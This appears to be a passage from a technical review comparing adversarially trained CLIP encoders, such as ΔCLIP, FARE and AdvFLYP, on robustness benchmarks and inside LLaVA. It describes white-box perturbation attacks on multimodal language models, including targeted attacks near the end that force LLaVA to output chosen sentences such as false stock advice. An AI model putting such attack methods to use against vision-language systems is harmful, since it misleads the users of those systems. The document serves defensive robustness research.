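| Training run | Samples seen | Estimated computation (ΔCLIP = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| FARE fine-tuning of L/14 | 2.56M | 0.2 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 5.2B | 53 |
| OpenAI's L/14, ordinary training | 13B | 85 |
| ΔCLIP-H/14 | 5.8B | 100 |
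| OpenCLIP's H/14, ordinary training | 34B | 460 |

By this estimate, ΔCLIP needed about 500 times as much computation as a FARE run, but only about a fifth as much as the ordinary training of an OpenCLIP encoder of the same size. The shortcuts made this possible, since training on all the samples at 336 pixels with four attack steps would have taken about nine times as much. The estimate leaves out the text encoder, the captioning part of the model and the separate run that produced the text encoder.

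Any organisation that can afford to train a large CLIP-type encoder can therefore also afford adversarial pretraining. It is still too expensive for most university groups, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) presents fine-tuning as the cheaper way to make CLIP robust.

### ΔCLIP under attack at 4/255

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP-H/14 with OpenAI's L/14 at 336 pixels and with L/14 encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 using TeCoA or FARE. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, at 100 iterations each. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

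| Test set | OpenAI's L/14 | TeCoA, L/14 | FARE, L/14 | ΔCLIP-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% → 0% | 74.9% → 42.5% | 70.8% → 35.4% | 74.8% → 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.1% → 0% | 74.4% → 41.9% | 80.2% → 40.7% | 91.3% → 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% → 0% | 54.2% → 34.3% | 56.7% → 30.9% | 68.3% → 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photos) | 77.5% → 0% | 19.8% → 3.0% | 23.7% → 2.6% | 46.1% → 21.6% |
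| ObjectNet (odd angles) | 71.7% → 0% | 39.6% → 13.1% | 43.9% → 9.7% | 63.3% → 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% → 0% | 37.8% → 8.5% | 63.8% → 12.7% | 91.7% → 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% → 0% | 78.4% → 29.7% | 76.3% → 27.2% | 95.1% → 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% → 0% | 22.5% → 6.5% | 18.2% → 11.1% | 37.8% → 5.0% |

On ImageNet, 80% of ΔCLIP's correct answers stay correct under the attack, compared with 57% for TeCoA and 50% for FARE. If ΔCLIP's flip distances had the same log-normal spread as assumed for ordinary encoders, their median would be about 7/255, compared with an estimated 0.28/255 for OpenAI's ordinary L/14. Adversarial training may well change the spread, so the 7/255 figure is only a rough guide, but the difference is far larger than any between ordinary encoders of different sizes.

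ΔCLIP's lead is wider on several datasets that the fine-tuned encoders had not trained on than it is on ImageNet. It beats TeCoA by 17.5 points on ImageNet and by nearly 40 on ImageNet-R, and it beats FARE by 75 points on Stanford Cars. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because the data aren't varied enough. The Cars result probably also reflects the original training data, as the Cars results for SigLIP and the LAION-2B encoders did.

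EuroSAT is the exception, with ΔCLIP scoring lower than FARE. But guessing among its ten classes would give about 10%, so none of the encoders shows useful robustness there.

The robustness also comes with some loss of clean accuracy. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet is close to that of OpenAI's L/14, which Wang and colleagues use as their reference. But an ordinary OpenCLIP L/14 trained on DataComp-1B reaches 79.2%, more than four points higher than ΔCLIP, with half the weights and smaller test images. That encoder processed more than twice as many samples during training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

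### Separating size from the other differences

ΔCLIP's lead can't be credited to its size, because it differs from the fine-tuned encoders in almost every respect:

| | TeCoA and FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in image encoder | 304M | 632M |
| Final image width | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
| Training data | OpenAI's set, then ImageNet | DataComp-1B |
| Attacked images seen | 2.56M | 5.76B |
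| Text used in adversarial training | Class names (TeCoA), none (FARE) | Web and synthetic captions |
| Training budget | 4/255 | 4/255, then 8/255 |
| PGD steps per image | 10 | 2, then 3, then 4 |

Wang and colleagues did not publish an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, but other results give some idea of how much each could contribute.

Model size probably explains only a small part of ΔCLIP's lead. In AdvXL, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added about two points when there was enough data, far less than that lead. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* also reports that an adversarially pretrained encoder of ViT-L size beats fine-tuned encoders of the same size when used in a language model.

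Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *delta clip l14 224*, released the weights of a ΔCLIP encoder with the same architecture and image size as the fine-tuned ones, but gave no robustness figures for it. Attacking it at 4/255 would allow a direct comparison with the fine-tuned encoders, without differences in size or resolution.

The effect of resolution is less clear. AdvXL's H/14 scored 68.2% when training ended at 224 pixels. With a further stage at 336 pixels and an extra PGD step in the first stage, it scored 69.8% under a stronger attack, so the two changes together seem to have brought a modest gain. The larger perturbation budget in ΔCLIP's last training stage could matter more, because raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 noticeably improved FARE's robustness on L/14.

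ΔCLIP used fewer PGD steps than FARE, so extra steps can't explain its lead. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten steps for FARE to compensate for short training. The results of AdvXL and ΔCLIP fit that reasoning, since two to four steps were enough to produce encoders that withstand strong attacks when training used billions of samples.

Training on ImageNet's classes still helps on ImageNet. AdvXL's H/14, which was also trained on DataComp-1B, reaches 69.8% robust accuracy, almost ten points above ΔCLIP. Most of this gap comes from AdvXL's higher clean accuracy. The shares of correct answers that stay correct under attack are similar, at 83% for AdvXL and 80% for ΔCLIP, even though AdvXL was tested with the full AutoAttack.

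This leaves the amount and variety of adversarial training as the most likely main cause of ΔCLIP's lead. Their effects are hard to separate at this scale, but researchers can use fine-tuning to test the effect of the data source with much less compute.

### Web images instead of ImageNet: AdvFLYP

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M instead of ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses essentially the same adversarial contrastive loss as ΔCLIP, with two PGD steps at 1/255. A fuller version adds two penalties that keep the attacked images' vectors, and their similarities to the captions, close to those for the unattacked images and those from the original encoder.

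AdvFLYP changes the images, the text and the loss together, but the control experiments partly separate their effects. The figures below are averages over 14 datasets other than ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Fine-tuning images | Text | Loss | Penalties | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification (TeCoA) | No | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | No | 31.2% |
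| Web | Web captions | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | No | 34.9% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification (TeCoA) | Yes | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive | Yes | 36.9% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | Yes | 37.7% |

When the text is just class names, the contrastive loss does slightly worse than TeCoA's classification loss, perhaps because a batch can contain several images of the same class, which the contrastive loss treats as mismatches. Giving each ImageNet photo its own generated caption raises robust accuracy by about three points over TeCoA with the same penalties. Switching from captioned ImageNet photos to web pairs adds only 0.8 points.

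Most of AdvFLYP's advantage therefore seems to come from varied text for each image rather than from the web images themselves. However, the web captions are much noisier than the generated ones, so better web captions might have widened that last gap. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also builds on the idea of varied text, fine-tuning with generated descriptions of about 50 words. ΔCLIP's synthetic captions may help for the same reason.

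On ImageNet, the order is reversed. Robust accuracy is 37.2% for PMG-AFT (a version of TeCoA with only the penalty on similarities), 34.3% with captioned ImageNet and 29.5% with web pairs. A comparison on ImageNet alone would therefore have favoured PMG-AFT, which does worst elsewhere.

The amount of data has a larger effect than its source. With the penalties, AdvFLYP reaches 31.8% robust accuracy after fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs and 37.7% after one million, while clean accuracy rises from 53.7% to 55.8%. Xing and colleagues stopped each run when robustness on a separate dataset no longer improved, so the larger set may also have allowed longer training. Using ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, raises robust accuracy with 100,000 pairs to 33.6%, a gain of less than two points, compared with almost six from ten times as much data.

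AdvFLYP also supports freezing the text encoder, as ΔCLIP does. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders, robust accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.9%. They suggest that because the attacker changes only the image, updating the text encoder distorts it without any benefit.

Even so, a better source of data can't account for most of ΔCLIP's lead. On ImageNet-R, using web pairs instead of ImageNet raises robust accuracy by only 1.5 points over PMG-AFT, from 41.0% to 42.5% under ten-step PGD at 1/255. ΔCLIP leads the fine-tuned encoders on the same dataset by about 40 points at 4/255. The attack budgets and encoders differ, but so large a gap suggests that most of it comes from the number of attacked images ΔCLIP was trained on, which was thousands of times greater.

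### Robust CLIP encoders from 2026

Several newer methods improve on TeCoA or FARE, but it is hard to tell from their published tests whether any of them outperforms ΔCLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses the perturbation budgets closest to ΔCLIP's. It fine-tunes CLIP on COCO and reports average robust accuracy about 12% higher than label-based methods such as TeCoA at 2/255, and about 6.5% higher at 4/255. ΔCLIP beats TeCoA by much more on most datasets at 4/255, but it also uses a larger encoder and was trained for far longer.

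Much of the other recent work uses a budget of 1/255, for which Wang and colleagues gave no ΔCLIP results. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* uses this budget for most of its tests, as does *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview that compares six defences on ViT-B/32. The overview finds that the defences without any training do better than TeCoA, PMG and FARE, but it uses only ten steps of PGD, so the ranking might not hold under AutoAttack.

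Researchers could answer part of the question with public weights. The *QT-AFT* page on Hugging Face has an L/14 encoder fine-tuned at 4/255 with ten PGD steps and generated captions. The smaller ΔCLIP encoder has the same architecture, so attacking both at 4/255 would show how much more robustness web-scale adversarial training gives than fine-tuning with good captions.

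## Robust encoders of different sizes inside LLaVA

Zero-shot classification uses one vector per image, but a multimodal language model uses far more of the encoder's output. An encoder whose predicted labels don't change under attack might therefore still cause the language model to make errors. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study by Hashmat Malik, Muzammal Naseer and Salman Khan, tests this by connecting eight encoders to the same language model.

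### How the encoder feeds the language model

The study uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins an image encoder to Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. OpenAI's L/14 turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patch vectors. A small network, the projection, converts each of these into the kind of vector Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then processes the converted patches together with the question and generates its answer one token at a time.

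Training has two stages, and the encoder stays frozen in both:

1. Train the projection on images with captions.
2. Train the projection and the language model on questions and instructions about images. Here Malik and colleagues used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model instead of changing all its weights.

For an image $x$, a question $p$ and a correct answer $y$, both stages minimize

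$$L(x, p, y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

The attack searches for a perturbation within the budget that maximizes the same loss. It backpropagates from the answer through Vicuna, the projection and the encoder to the pixels, so it is a white-box attack on the whole system.

The eight encoders are:

| Encoder | Architecture | Weights | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 304M | None |
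| FARE | ViT-L/14 | 304M | Fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet |
| Sim-CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 304M | Fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet, also keeping close to the original vectors |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | ViT-B/16 | 86M | From scratch on ImageNet labels |
| AdvXL-H | ViT-H/14 | 632M | Web image-text pairs, then ImageNet |
| AdvXL-G | ViT-g/14 | 1.01B | Web image-text pairs, then ImageNet |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ViT-L/14 | 304M | Web image-text pairs only |
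| AdvXLCLIP-H | ViT-H/14 | 632M | Web image-text pairs only |

AdvXL-G is the ViT-g/14, despite the capital "G" in its name. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which also puts the AdvXL encoders into LLaVA, lists it with 1 billion weights, far too few for the ViT-bigG/14.

Malik and colleagues describe the two AdvXLCLIP encoders as versions of AdvXL without the ImageNet stage, but they may be the public ΔCLIP encoders. AdvXLCLIP-L is an L/14, like the smaller ΔCLIP, whereas AdvXL's main experiments used an L/16. LLaVA also scores nearly the same on clean images with AdvXLCLIP-H as with ΔCLIP-H (42.3% and 42.7% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos). If they are the same encoders, the L version was made for 224-pixel images and the H version for 336-pixel ones, so the pair differs in resolution as well as size.

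It is also unclear whether the study trained LLaVA with FARE and Sim-CLIP. It describes every system as having gone through both training stages, but it also calls these two "plug-and-play" baselines, which would mean they were inserted into a LLaVA trained around ordinary CLIP. That could put them at a disadvantage, but it wouldn't affect comparisons among the other encoders.

### Why ordinary CLIP scores 12% under one attack and zero under another

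Malik and colleagues ran two attacks on 500 images from each dataset. The first runs 100 iterations of APGD in 16-bit precision against a single correct answer. The second, APGD-Ensemble, attacks several correct answers and, like Schlarmann and colleagues, re-attacks the surviving images in 32-bit precision. In the study's tables, a star marks the ensemble results, which cover only the 8/255 budget.

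With ordinary CLIP, average accuracy on four question-answering datasets at 8/255 is 12.48% under the first attack and 0% under the second. The first attack can miss so many correct answers because each question has several human answers, and a model typically gets full credit for any answer that at least three people gave. If seven people answered "cat" and three answered "kitten", an attack on "cat" alone may leave the model answering "kitten", which still counts as correct.

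The weaker attack's results on TextVQA are another warning sign. Ordinary CLIP scored 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255, but a perfect attack could never do worse with the larger budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

The choice of attack also changes how the robust encoders compare. At 8/255, FARE and AdvXL-H score almost the same under the first attack (25.9% and 25.8%), but AdvXL-H scores seven points higher than FARE under the ensemble.

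### The smaller encoder that beat AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G

These are average accuracies on OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge), TextVQA, VQAv2 and VizWiz, in percent, for seven of the encoders:

| Encoder | Weights | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 304M | 54.55 | 14.04 | 12.48 | 0 |
| FARE | 304M | 48.54 | 30.93 | 25.92 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | 304M | 46.37 | 28.00 | 21.77 | 13.12 |
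| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 86M | 36.60 | 26.12 | 19.08 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 632M | 44.58 | 35.26 | 25.76 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | 1.01B | 45.81 | 35.18 | 27.57 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 304M | 51.86 | 43.01 | 32.53 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L has less than a third as many weights as AdvXL-G but scores 7.8 points higher at 4/255. With 2,000 questions in total, each average has a sampling error of roughly one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain that lead. The 0.08-point gap between AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G is well within sampling error.

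Most of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead comes from better answers to questions about unattacked images. At 4/255, it keeps 83% of its clean score, compared with 79% for AdvXL-H and 77% for AdvXL-G. Under the ensemble attack, all three keep 48% to 50%. The three encoders therefore seem about equally hard to fool, but AdvXLCLIP-L gives the language model more useful information from unattacked images.

The ImageNet stage is a likely reason for the difference, because it trains an encoder to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, a task that seldom requires details such as lettering. On clean TextVQA images, AdvXL-H scores 21.0%, while AdvXLCLIP-H, which is the same size but did not go through that stage, scores 42.3%. TextVQA alone accounts for about two fifths of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over AdvXL-G at 4/255.

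AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE are both L/14 encoders, so comparing them holds size fixed. AdvXLCLIP-L is 12 points ahead both at 4/255 and under the ensemble attack. This supports the earlier estimate that size explains little of ΔCLIP's lead over fine-tuned encoders. However, the two encoders also differ in their original training data, captions and number of attacked images, and this result doesn't establish which of those matters most.

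Malik and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about language. They argue that adversarial training on image-text pairs is the critical factor and that scale without text is insufficient. Part of their evidence is a test that needs no language model. They trained a linear map $W$ from each robust encoder's vectors to those of ordinary CLIP by minimizing

$$1 - \cos\big(\phi_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x),\, W\phi_{\mathrm{robust}}(x)\big)$$

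averaged over a set of images. They then used the mapped vectors for zero-shot classification under ten-step PGD at 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on a range of datasets. Encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet labels did much worse, and so did ViT-B/16 (AT) when they put it into LLaVA.

But the encoders trained without text were also trained on far fewer images, and ViT-B/16 is the smallest encoder in the LLaVA comparison. None of these tests includes a large encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions, so they can't separate the benefit of text from the benefit of more data. An adversarially trained version of DINOv2, which learns from images alone, would be a fairer test. The study still gives good evidence that ImageNet labels are a poor choice for adversarially training an encoder that will be used with a language model.

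### What a larger encoder adds

Pairs of encoders with similar training give the fairest evidence on size. For each pair, the next table shows the larger encoder's score minus the smaller one's. Caption differences are averaged over COCO and Flickr30k and given in points of CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. The other differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

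| Pair | Test | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL-G minus AdvXL-H | Captions | +2.8 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| | OKVQA | +0.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| | TextVQA | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H minus AdvXLCLIP-L | Captions | +3.9 | +5.3 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| | OKVQA | +1.1 | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| | TextVQA | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.3 |

The larger encoder does better in nearly every comparison, but most of the differences are small enough that each alone could be due to chance, and the larger encoder usually does better on clean images too. Doubling the encoder's size from L to H raises the caption score under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 44.3.

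On VizWiz, however, AdvXL-G trails AdvXL-H by 2.9 points at 4/255, so their four-dataset averages are level. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists what appear to be AdvXLCLIP-H's results under the ensemble attack, including 15.6% on VizWiz, compared with 23.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. If the listing is right, the larger encoder averages 24.5% over the four datasets, slightly below the smaller one's 25.9%.

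VizWiz is an odd test of robustness, however. Blind people took its photos, and many of its questions can't be answered from them, so a model can earn credit by answering "unanswerable" whatever the image contains. Under the ensemble attack, FARE beats AdvXLCLIP-L by about a point on VizWiz but trails it by at least ten points on each of the other three datasets.

### ΔCLIP inside LLaVA

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues put ΔCLIP-H into LLaVA and tested it with a sequence of attacks like the ensemble above. Each cell gives the scores on clean images, under attack at 4/255, and under attack at 8/255.

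| Encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's L/14 | 121.7 → 4.4 → 2.6 | 71.5% → 0.3% → 0.0% | 37.0% → 0.0% → 0.0% |
| TeCoA, L/14 | 94.0 → 41.1 → 25.0 | 61.8% → 31.3% → 22.4% | 19.5% → 10.5% → 5.1% |
| FARE, L/14 | 106.8 → 52.8 → 30.4 | 66.4% → 30.5% → 20.7% | 26.2% → 10.2% → 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP-H/14 | 120.1 → 100.1 → 76.4 | 74.8% → 59.6% → 41.1% | 42.7% → 29.8% → 17.7% |

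With ordinary CLIP, the stronger attack leaves 0.3% accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255, compared with 28.4% under the single-answer attack in the June 2026 study. All of that study's 4/255 averages therefore probably overstate robustness to some extent.

Inside LLaVA, ΔCLIP-H keeps its large lead over the fine-tuned encoders, with almost no loss on clean images. Its higher resolution (336 pixels against 224) probably explains little of the lead under attack. When Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at 336 pixels, its COCO score at 8/255 under the ensemble attack was 17.9, lower than the 30.4 here, although the images and attack details differ.

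Size probably isn't the main reason either. AdvXLCLIP-L is half the size of ΔCLIP-H, yet it reaches 37.6% on VQAv2 and 16.4% on TextVQA under the ensemble attack at 8/255, within four points of ΔCLIP-H on both. Its COCO score of 53.1 is much further behind, but FARE's lower score suggests that the June 2026 attack was stronger on captioning.

Both groups also tried adversarial training of the whole system, using attacked images in LLaVA's second stage. With ordinary CLIP, Wang and colleagues ended up with an unusable model, and Malik and colleagues saw clean question-answering accuracy fall from 54.5% to 36.5% while accuracy under the ensemble attack stayed at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under the ensemble attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The gain under attack exceeds every question-answering gain from a larger encoder in the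 table above.

The groups disagree about whether to update the encoder during this training. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated ΔCLIP-H at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, and training at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy at that budget from 41.1% to 52.4%. The low learning rate may have protected the encoder's existing robustness.

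Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false advice to sell stocks. They used six target sentences with ten photos each. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded with OpenAI's encoder and never with the adversarially trained ones. At 16/255, far above the budgets used in training, it succeeded 65% of the time with FARE and 55% with ΔCLIP-H, a difference of six cases out of 60. ΔCLIP-H's larger size and web-scale adversarial training gave little extra protection at this budget. Adversarially training the whole system, including the language model, at 8/255 reduced the rate to 3.3%.
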